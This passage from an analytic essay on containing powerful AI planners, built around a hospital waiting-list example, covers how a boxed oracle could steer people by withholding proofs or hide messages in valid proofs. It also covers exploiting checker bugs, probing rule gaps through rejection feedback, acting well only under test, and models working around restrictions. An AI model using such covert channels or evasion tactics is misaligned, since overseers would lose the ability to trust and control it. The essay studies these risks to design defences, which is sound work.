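That freedom to withhold matters more when people ask many questions. One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that people can recover a puzzle's full solution by asking whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 0, and so on for each later digit. The hospital could obtain a staff rota this way, using at most 1,000 questions if the rota consists of 500 yes-or-no choices. If only one rota meets the rules, the oracle can only reveal it or withhold it. But if millions do, the oracle can steer the managers to whichever it prefers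 by withholding proofs of the others, even though every "proved" it gives is true.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes using interactive proofs with a boxed AI. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover a series of random questions, and a false claim has only a tiny, known chance of passing. This can settle some statements whose written proofs would be impossibly long.

### Messages hidden in valid proofs

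Most people who ask for a proof want to read it, which means reading a text of unlimited length written by an untrusted system. Even a correct proof can carry a message, because the AI can add lemmas (intermediate results) that the theorem doesn't need and spell something out in them.

A program can delete the unused lemmas, but the order of the remaining ones can also hold a message. If 100 lemmas can go in any order, their order can encode about 65 characters. So the program should also sort them by a fixed rule and replace every name with a number. The resulting standard-form proof is much harder to read, because the original names and structure were there to help the reader.

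Even this leaves the AI free to choose among different proofs of the same lemma. In September 2026, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has suggested that it contains a message. But if each of those theorems had just two possible proofs, the choices between them could encode about 3,700 characters, which is more than the hospital's written plan, and sorting and renaming would not remove any of them. To close this channel, the program would have to output the proof selected by a fixed rule, such as the shortest one, but finding the shortest proof is generally far harder than checking a given one.

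Discarding the proof text removes the channel completely, but also removes anything people could have learned from the proof. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began presenting it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and he "had nothing". Someone who sees only "proved" is worse off than Fortnow was, but they do know that a proof exists, so they can look for their own without worrying that the statement is false.

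### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up. A proof checker rejects a bad proof, and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so he considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

This is persuasive for a model that makes mistakes, but less so for one that searches for any input that makes the checker print "proved". Exploiting a bug in the checker is the only way to get a false theorem accepted, and it may be the easiest way to get a very hard true one accepted. A stronger search is more likely to find such a bug. The format is therefore only as robust as the checker's code, even though the mathematics behind it holds however clever the prover is.

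Designers can run several independently written checkers, so that a bad proof has to exploit a bug in each to be accepted. They can also restrict what the checkers receive. Lean, the proof language Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem, allows a file to run programs while Lean processes it, so an isolated machine should process any untrusted file and pass only the bare logical steps to the checkers. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), Jason Rute urged Lean's users to thoroughly test Comparator, a tool for checking that a submission proves the intended theorem, before anyone really needed it. He also wanted them to settle how to specify target theorems.

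### What provers delivered in 2026

Bob complained that his own field, AI safety theory, mostly needs people to think up the right theorems, so a box that could only prove them would have put it "maybe a week or a month ahead". He was less dismissive about mathematics in general, where AI made major progress in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night in October, which solved 372 major open problems, some of them with Lean proofs. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems that OpenAI gave it. Such a low success rate matters less here than it would in most tools, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

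Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, and asks whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies them all. According to the hypothesis, there is some *c* > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a much smaller factor,

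2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, this removes the support for many results about the difficulty of other problems, though those results may still be true.

If people had seen only "proved", they would have lost almost nothing of practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. But theorists would have lost a lot. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali were able to post simpler proofs within days because OpenAI had published its own.

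Formal proofs of software are a better answer to Bob, because people can state the theorem in advance and use the result the same day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A typical proof shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, while ordinary testing tries only some of those inputs.

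*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, an operating system kernel, by hand took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. By comparison, Claude's proofs ran to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. However, nobody was going to spend 20 person-years verifying each of the 123 libraries by hand.

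People could read the proofs in all of these projects, so none of them used the strict format. The projects show that AI can now supply machine-checked answers in bulk, but they don't test whether the strict format would contain a hostile system.

### Proving the wrong statement

A checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures what people meant. The difference between the formal statement and the intended meaning is the specification gap. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, lists three ways a statement can be wrong and still pass. It may be vacuous, because its assumptions can never all hold and so anything follows from them. It may prove less than its author claims, or more than is true of the thing its author had in mind.

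A hospital could easily make the first mistake. Suppose its managers obtain a proof that no operation will lack staff, assuming that two anaesthetists are present in every theatre on every shift. If the hospital employs too few anaesthetists for that ever to happen, the theorem is still true, but it gives the managers no assurance about actual staffing.

An expert has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that Lean proofs are very sensitive to how people formulate the theorem. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, researchers at the company Succinct report that a mistake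 in the definitions they had trusted weakened one theorem. Claude still proved the stronger version that their paper claimed, although the weaker one would have been easier. An oracle that wanted to mislead them would presumably have proved the weaker one. The researchers found most of their problems only after building a tool to audit the statements.

The format also excludes claims that are obvious to people but awkward to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short, elegant proof that relies on the fact that a computer can compare strings bit by bit in a reasonable time. No human reader would ask for a proof of that fact, and proving it in Lean is very complicated. Formalizing such claims may be getting easier quickly, however. The post began as an explanation of why one of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI released one before the post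 was published.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but Green and Szeider's experience supports the same conclusion. A stronger prover does not narrow the specification gap, and it will prove a badly worded statement sooner.

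### Correct answers that people should not publish

An answer can be dangerous even when its proof is valid and the statement proved is exactly what people meant. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

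A proof checker would have accepted a correct proof of any of these weaknesses, because it cannot assess what people will do with a theorem. In cryptography, the certificate that proves a weakness can itself be a usable attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, earlier in the year, researchers used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Green points out that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Anthropic could publish the attack because it affected no system in use.

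Besides guarding against hidden messages, discarding the proof text avoids giving attackers a method for breaking the system. Defenders need to know that a system is weak so that they can replace it, but they can usually do that without knowing the method. The joint statement works much like a one-bit answer, because it urges a faster move to newer standards without explaining how to break the old ones. Even so, attackers would learn where to look from a verdict about one named cipher.

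Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for asking the question, but people still have to decide before they ask who should see the answer.

### Checking a plan against a model of the world

A research program called guaranteed safe AI would apply the same format to plans. A mathematical world model describes how actions change the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model, either with certainty or with high enough probability. The plan has to be in a formal language that the verifier can process.

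At the hospital, much of this is feasible. The model could include every bed, theatre and member of staff. The specification could require that no ward ever has more patients than beds, that every operation has a surgeon, an anaesthetist and two nurses, and that the waiting list falls to 2,800 within twelve months. A checker could verify all of that for every day of the year, more reliably than a manager with a spreadsheet.

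The ten-day letter passes all these checks. If enough patients fail to reply, it meets the target at once, without using any beds or nurses. The managers could add a rule against removing patients who still need surgery, but "treat patients well" is not a formula, so they would have to anticipate each way of treating patients badly.

Omissions from the model are harder to notice. Suppose the model includes staff hours but not wear on equipment. Cancelling maintenance then frees staff and does no harm in the model, so this bad plan looks better than the alternatives. Any planner that searches the model thoroughly will choose it, and the verifier will confirm that it is safe.

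The same problem limits any numerical guarantee. If harm has probability at most ε when the model is right, and the model is wrong in some way that matters with probability δ, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If a proof shows that a plan has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm in the model, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, the proof guarantees only that the real chance of harm is at most 5.1%. Better proofs can reduce the 0.1% but not the 5%, and a strong planner increases the 5% by seeking out plans that depend on the model's errors.

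Writing a world model by hand for each decision would take too long, so designers may want an AI to write it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by asking five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict audit of whether the formal model ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 of those 134 exactly matched the researchers' reference model. The most common error was adding structure that the reference did not contain.

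Claude Opus 5 passed the consistency audit every time, on both the games and a harder set of open-ended situations, but it matched the reference in only one of 27 game attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, matched it nine times. These figures probably overstate the problem, because reasonable people can divide the same situation into different states, and the comparison counts some of those differences as errors. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning and scored only first attempts. But unlike the games, a hospital doesn't have known rules. If an AI invented a transfer agreement with a neighbouring hospital, the verifier could pass a plan that sends 600 patients there.

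Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal methods, but being told that a system is formally verified doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people mean so many different things by the phrase. The verifier of a program can work from the compiled code and a precise description of the chip. The hospital has no such description of how a frightened patient responds to a letter, so its managers could reasonably trust a proof that the rota is feasible and still read the plan themselves.

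## Restricting the actions a plan may contain

Even if managers can't describe their patients precisely enough to prove that a plan is good, they can still limit what it may contain. They can do this with an action vocabulary, a fixed set of step types from which the planner must build every plan. A simple program rejects any plan that contains anything else before anyone reads it.

### Writing an action vocabulary

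The designers first list the step types and give each one typed arguments. For example, a date must fall within the next twelve months, and a clinic must come from an approved list. They then state each step's preconditions, which must hold before the step can happen, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. Computer scientists have built several formal "action languages" for describing steps this way. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) explains that these languages include a law of inertia, under which anything a step does not affect stays the same.

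Three entries in the hospital's vocabulary might look like this:

| Step type | Arguments | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a session | Theatre, date, surgeon, anaesthetist, two nurses | The theatre is free; all four people are qualified, available and within their weekly hours | The theatre and the staff are busy that day; four patients can have surgery |
| Hire | Role, start date, contract of 3, 6 or 12 months | The budget covers the salary | The budget falls; one more person is available from the start date |
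| Refer a patient | Patient, approved clinic | The patient agrees; the clinic has a free slot within eight weeks | The clinic has one slot fewer; the patient stays on the list until the operation |

The checker goes through a plan in order, starting from the hospital's current state, *s*₀. It accepts step *i* only if the step's type is in the vocabulary, its arguments have the right types and its preconditions hold in state *s*ᵢ₋₁. It then applies the step's effects to get *s*ᵢ. If any step fails, the checker rejects the whole plan.

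The planner cannot produce the ten-day letter or the cancelled maintenance, however hard it searches, if its vocabulary has no steps for them. But under the law of inertia, any effect the designers forgot to list counts as no effect, so the action descriptions can leave out wear on equipment, just as the hospital's world model did.

It also helps to label each step by how serious its effects are. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort software tools into four types. A pure tool only computes something, a read tool looks at data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes one that nobody can undo. They classify tools by their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because people will have read it. Each type has a rule, such as reading the current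 data before changing it, or waiting for the user's confirmation before doing anything destructive. By this standard, scheduling a session is a write, while referring a patient is probably destructive, since the patient and the clinic will both act on the referral.

### Why safe steps do not make a safe plan

With 20 step types, there are 20^12 plans of 12 steps, or about 4 × 10^15. Choosing one of them takes 52 bits, compared with five for an oracle that picks from 32 plans. A reviewer who read one plan a second would need about 130 million years to read them all. This count excludes the steps' arguments. If each step type allowed 100 combinations of arguments, there would be about 4 × 10^39 plans.

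People can therefore vet the 20 step types, and perhaps the 400 ordered pairs, but not all the plans. Even if only one plan in a billion were both harmful and high-scoring, there would be about four million such plans before counting the steps' arguments, and the planner has to find only one.

Some harmful plans just repeat a harmless step. Suppose the designer had required only that the clinic accepts referrals, and each referral took the patient off the hospital's list. The planner could then refer 1,200 patients to one small clinic and meet the hospital's target in an afternoon. Every referral would be valid, and many patients might welcome theirs, but the clinic could take years to see them all. The version in the table prevents this because the clinic has a limited number of slots and patients stay on the list until their operations. Limiting the number of steps would also prevent it,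 unless one step could refer a whole batch of patients.

Other harms occur only when different steps are combined. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work properly.

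Designers might try to avoid counting plans by approving one decision at a time, using a table that gives the right next step for every situation. *Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) showed why this usually fails. If a situation consists of *n* yes-or-no facts, there are 2^*n* situations, so 30 facts about the hospital would need a table with about a billion rows. Ginsberg also counted the circuits that could store such a table more compactly, and found that a typical table would still need on the order of 2^*n* components. Some tables compress well, but mainly when the right action can be read almost directly from the facts, which Ginsberg expected to be rare outside simple problems.

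### Steps that can do anything

One expressive step type can undo the whole restriction. If the 20 step types include "run this code", the planner can put into the code whatever the other 19 leave out. A 1,000-character program takes 8,000 bits at 8 bits per character, so almost all of the planner's choice would lie inside a single argument that the checker can't interpret. "Instruct this contractor" has the same effect, because the contractor could send the ten-day letter on the planner's behalf.

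Ginsberg made a similar objection to a proposal to include "plan" among the actions in the table. He agreed that this avoids the problem of size, but the table then only stores plans the system already has, and another program makes the difficult decisions. Free text can raise the same problem less obviously. A "send a letter" step looks harmless, but it lets the planner decide what the letter says, so the hospital should offer fixed templates with typed blanks for the name, date and clinic.

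A system can allow plans to contain limited programming. Kovalenko and Redchych let a model send several tool calls at once, and a later call can use part of an earlier result, such as the identifier of an event the earlier call found, but the plan can't include any other computation. They chose this over ordinary code so that a program could work out in advance which calls are redundant and which interfere with each other.

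### Writing new rules for each request

Language-model agents already work with something close to an action vocabulary, because they affect the outside world through tool calls, each with a name and typed arguments. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that every MCP call goes through the same method, so a single gateway can check them all. Agents act while still deciding what to do, whereas a planner finishes its plan first, but the same checks could apply to the plan's steps before anyone carries them out.

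The main difficulty is that different requests need different tools, so rules broad enough for every request will also allow most attacks. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) therefore give an agent a new set of rules for each request, following the security principle of least privilege, which means allowing only what the task requires. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is blocked. If a manager asked for next month's theatre rota, the rules might let the agent schedule sessions only in that month, and not let it make referrals or hire staff.

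A language model writes these rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then compares the two versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the new ones would allow, the change takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but cannot grow without approval, even if someone has tricked the model that writes the rules.

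Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. Approval was automatic in these tests, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo instead, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. The conditions on arguments seem to matter a lot, since a simpler defence that removed whole tools stopped fewer attacks and completed fewer tasks.

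*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text could persuade the model to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses this well if the approver pays attention. Harm done through permitted calls is harder to prevent. An attacker might persuade a travel-booking agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another, and no rule about bookings would catch it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover such attacks, and they left two of them out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't restrict the text an agent writes to its user, which is a planner's only output.

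These tests covered attacks by outsiders, which differ from the threat posed by a planner that searches for high-scoring plans. When Progent blocks a call, its default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and carry on. This helps an honest agent that has made a mistake, but each rejection also gives a strong planner information about which plans will pass, so repeated attempts become a search for gaps in the rules. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A hospital could send rejected plans to a person instead of back to the planner, though this would take more staff time.

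### Labels on tools

Rules about single calls would not have prevented the calendar leak, because the agent was allowed to send emails. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is, and how far to trust its output. Rules can then restrict how information moves from one step to the next. They always block some sequences, such as putting private data into an email, and require others, such as telling everyone about a changed meeting. A third group needs no confirmation, and the user decides about the rest. The hospital could use the same scheme to keep diagnoses out of letters to outside firms and to require a notice to the patient after every rescheduled operation.

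Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules and none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still move a meeting and tell people about it. The check used a formal model rather than a working agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks the rules would stop an agent from completing. They accept that stronger guarantees may make agents less useful.

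MCP already has optional labels, including one for destructive tools, but they are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. They also trained small models to behave as the labels require. In one 4-billion-parameter model, task success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The model's tendency to ask before destructive actions carried over only partly to the new tools, apparently because it had learned to be cautious with certain tool names rather than certain effects.

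*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) takes a similar approach, using prompts and training to encourage agents to choose the least powerful tool that works and escalate only as a last resort. Both methods could save time by reducing how often an agent is blocked. Neither replaces a separate checker, because a trained habit, unlike a fixed rule about a tool, can fail when the tool is unfamiliar to the agent.

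### Blocking steps that nobody can undo

A designer who can't foresee every harmful plan might at least insist that people can reverse whatever they do. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it. Someone who knows the tools first writes down how each one can be reversed, and gives a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for confidence in that judgment. There are five categories, shown here with hospital examples:

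| Can anyone undo it? | Score | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, exactly | *w* | Schedule a session, then cancel it |
| Yes, while some condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 | Book an agency nurse, with cancellation allowed until two days before |
| Partly, at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Hire someone, then end the contract early and pay compensation |
| No, it uses something up | 0 | Operate on a patient |
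| No, it affects the outside world | 0 | Send a letter |

POLAR gives a sequence of steps the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks anything below 0.80, so one irreversible step blocks the whole sequence, however safe the others are. But the score doesn't reflect the total of many small losses. Twelve steps that each score 0.81 pass together, even if undoing them would cost the hospital compensation for each one.

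Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while stronger models generally did worse. The largest drop was in the shop, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered goods, an ordinary customer request, 150 times.

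The gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test of one small model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues told the gate to accept only exact reversals. The airline had none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may make so many bad changes that stopping them is an improvement. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. The approach has a more basic problem in hospitals, because patients need operations that nobody can undo. It would make more sense to require reversibility for administrative steps and leave decisions about surgery to surgeons.

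### Charging for broken rules

A strict vocabulary gives no guidance when every available plan breaks some rule. Tummala and Inclezan assign penalty points to each rule so that the planner can compare violations. They use a formal language in which a rule can permit, forbid or require an action under stated conditions, and can override another rule. In their traffic example, driving past a "Do not enter" sign carries three penalty points and rolling through a stop sign carries two.

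The planner minimizes penalties first and travel time second, or the reverse in an emergency. In one example, the normal plan broke no rules and took 67 units of time, while the emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 penalty points. This ordering is safer than subtracting penalties from a single score. If a hospital's planner scored one point for each patient taken off the list and lost 50 for cancelling a follow-up clinic, it would cancel the clinic whenever doing so took more than 50 patients off the list. If it minimized penalties first, it would never cancel the clinic while a plan with fewer penalty points was available.

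Some rules should never be traded off against other goals. Tummala and Inclezan add a hard constraint that requires the planner to follow rules that protect people, such as stopping for pedestrians, even in an emergency. In one test, their emergency plan took three steps because the car stopped at a crossing. An earlier system that ignored the rules in emergencies produced a two-step plan in which the car drove through without stopping.

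In the rest of that three-step plan, the car reaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25 and leaves it at 45 mph on a road with a limit of 15. Driving to the crossing at 65 mph would have scored the same, because the model assigns the same travel time to every speed above 55 mph and the same three-point penalty to every excess of 20 mph or more. The hard constraint covered only hazards that someone had marked as dangerous to people, and speeding was not among them.

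The extra reasoning also slowed traffic planning. The new system needed up to about 19 seconds for a plan, compared with under two for the earlier one, mainly because it had to choose a speed for every stretch of road. It was faster than the earlier system in a second test domain, which involved moving between rooms. A hospital could easily wait 19 seconds for a year's plan, but planning time would probably grow quickly with thousands of patients and many possible dates.

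### Whether safe action sets suit general-purpose AI

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI systems to avoid strategies that people can't follow, describes safe action sets as a sensible precaution for low-risk, well-understood settings. For example, an AI that manages a data centre's workload can act freely within limits that engineers know to be safe. But the paper describes the method as "Not for general-purpose AI". Real-world tasks can usually be done in very many ways, so it is hard to restrict an AI to the safe ones. One of the paper's examples is stopping a computer-using agent from fully deleting files. The agent might still overwrite a file with blanks, or change the password and lose it.

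Progent offers the best reply. A model can write a small set of safe actions for each request, and a fixed program can make sure that the set doesn't grow without approval, so nobody has to write one set for everything an assistant might do. Benchmark results show that this can work across banking, travel, email and office tasks without much loss. Doshi and colleagues would give up more generality, arguing that developers should build narrow agents for particular tasks because it is hard even to state what safety requires of an agent that can do anything.

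Writing rules for each request answers the objection about breadth better than the one about multiple routes to the same result. Rules for a single request still allow many plans, and a stronger planner will search more of them. The request can also lead to rules that are too permissive. For example, a model that writes its own rules and is asked to "cut the waiting list by 30%" could reasonably decide that the task requires permission to remove names.

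The hospital's theatre schedule is a fairly similar case to the data centre. The hospital's managers could list the types of step, argue about their preconditions, and add a new type when the planner's proposals turn out to be too limited. For example, they could add a step that lets a clerk remove a patient from the schedule after confirming that the operation took place elsewhere. An assistant that handles whatever the staff ask would need a new vocabulary of steps for every request, and the managers would rarely have time to read it.

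## Limiting a plan's length and horizon

Even a small action vocabulary allows far more plans than anyone could read, and the number multiplies with every step, so a designer might also insist on short plans. "Short" can mean that a plan has few steps or that it takes little time to carry out. It can also mean that the plan has a short scoring horizon, which is the stretch of future time whose outcomes count towards its score. Three of the hospital's possible plans show how loosely these are related:

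| Plan | Steps | Time to carry out | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to everyone on the list and remove those who don't reply | 2 | Ten days | Patients lose their places within weeks |
| Cancel follow-up care and maintenance, and move the staff into theatre | 3 | Twelve months | Complications and breakdowns from month thirteen |
| Operate on 1,200 extra patients on Saturdays, four to a session | 300 | Twelve months | Little, if the staff can sustain it |

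All three plans have the same scoring horizon, because the managers count the names on the list after twelve months. A 100-step limit would block the Saturday sessions and allow both bad plans. A one-month limit on carrying out the plan would leave only the letter. A limit on duration can also make things worse, because fast plans give people less time to notice a mistake and stop.

### What counts as a step

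*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a legal limit on how many actions an AI agent may take in a row without human involvement. Existing rules often rely on the computing power used in training, but much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation while it works. Regulators can also count actions without observing the state of the world. The simplest version of the rule extends the limit gradually. If people know that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, they may allow *T*.

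This assumes that developers can spot and exclude any action that is harmful on its own. That is plausible for an action like scheduling an operation, but "run this program" is also one action, and the program may contain a million others. Limiting a plan's length therefore does little to constrain it unless the designer also limits how much each step can do.

For ambitious goals, a limit on length may favor the worst plans. One reader of Bensinger's argument about random plans thought it was true but almost circular. The reader's reason was that a short plan for a superhumanly hard task might well be to run an untrusted program on a large computer and do what it recommends, in which case the danger would come from the powerful AI that the plan says to run. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of why such plans are deadly. Either way, someone who asks for a cure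 for cancer in five steps is asking for a plan that leaves the work to another system.

It is also hard to know that the shorter sequences are safe. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes harm takes about 3,000 harmless runs, and people must wait long enough afterwards for any delayed harm to appear. Osogami points out that an agent might recognize a test and behave well, or behave well until a set date. Harmless runs would then be little evidence that longer runs are safe.

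### Chains of short plans

Ten approved ten-step plans make a hundred-step plan if each starts where the last one ended. Suppose the hospital's planner proposes postponing ten follow-up clinics by a month, and the managers agree. A month later it proposes the same thing again. After ten plans the clinics are ten months late, although nobody approved a ten-month delay. The managers could compare each proposal with the original timetable instead of last month's, but then they would be reviewing a hundred-step plan, which the limit was meant to prevent.

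Episodic reward removes the planner's incentive to use early plans to prepare for later ones, but its operators can accidentally restore that incentive. Suppose an investment firm starts a new copy of a trading program each morning, gives it the previous copy's investments, and scores it on that day's profit. A version that leaves good investments for its successor will eventually earn more per day than one that takes every profit immediately. If the firm compares versions over a hundred days and keeps the best, it selects for long-term planning even though each score covers a single day.

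Short plans do help with forgetting. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that break a safety rule stated many turns earlier, with no attacker involved. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5. If *h*ₜ is the chance that step *t* breaks a rule when no earlier step has, the chance of completing *T* steps without a violation is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) ⋯ (1 − *h*_T).

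Shen and colleagues show that an agent will almost surely break a rule eventually if its chance of doing so at each step stays above a sequence whose sum grows without limit. At a constant 0.1% per step, the risk is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. They propose restating the relevant rules and having a separate program check each action before it takes effect. Restating the rules at the start of each plan in a chain of short plans provides part of the same benefit.

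Breaks between plans also let people catch early mistakes. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that small errors early in a long run can grow into severe failures whose cause is hard to trace. Checkpoints and frequent replanning reduce this risk but take time. They help much more with accidental mistakes than with a planner that benefits when people review its work in pieces.

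### Harm after the deadline

The scoring horizon affects which plan the planner ranks highest. In an invented example, the hospital's list would stay at 4,000 with no changes. Saturday sessions cut it by 100 names a month. Cancelling follow-up care and maintenance cuts it by 130 a month for a year, after which complications and broken equipment add 110 a month.

| Month | Names left with Saturday sessions | Names left with deferred care |
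|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 3,400 | 3,220 |
| 12 | 2,800 | 2,440 |
| 13 | 2,700 | 2,550 |
| 14 | 2,600 | 2,660 |
| 18 | 2,200 | 3,100 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 3,760 |

Deferring care scores 360 names better than not deferring it over twelve months, but 2,160 names worse over 24 months, because the harm comes after the first twelve months.

The managers could extend the horizon to 24 months, but a stronger search might then find a plan whose problems begin in month 25. They could also count every overdue follow-up appointment as a name on the list. If deferring care left 900 appointments overdue at month 12, its score would be 3,340 and the Saturday sessions would score better. This method only counts delayed problems the managers have thought of, so it would not reveal the wear on the equipment.

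Although a short horizon hides one source of danger, it removes another, which is the incentive for longer schemes. A planner scored at twelve months gains nothing from making itself impossible to replace in year three, while one scored over ten years might gain a lot.

Shortening the horizon therefore doesn't make a planner steadily safer. Going from ten years to one mostly removes its reasons to look after staff and equipment. A much shorter horizon would leave it too little time to do serious damage, but how short depends on its abilities. A month may be too short for a weak planner to gain influence over the hospital's managers but long enough for a strong one.

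### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

Another argument for short horizons is unrelated to schemes. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon, over which people judge the results, from the planning horizon, over which the planner adds up rewards when choosing what to do. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the planning horizon. A reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, so the planner looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99.

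The planner estimates from data how the world responds to its actions, then plans as if the estimate were correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, it loses no more value, compared with the best possible policy, than

(γ_eval − γ)*R*_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2*R*_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2|*S*||*A*||Π| / δ) / 2*n*).

Here γ_eval is the discount factor for the evaluation horizon, *R*_max is the largest reward, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and *n* is the number of times each action appears in each state in the data. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and |Π| is the number of policies that would be best under at least one possible way the world works.

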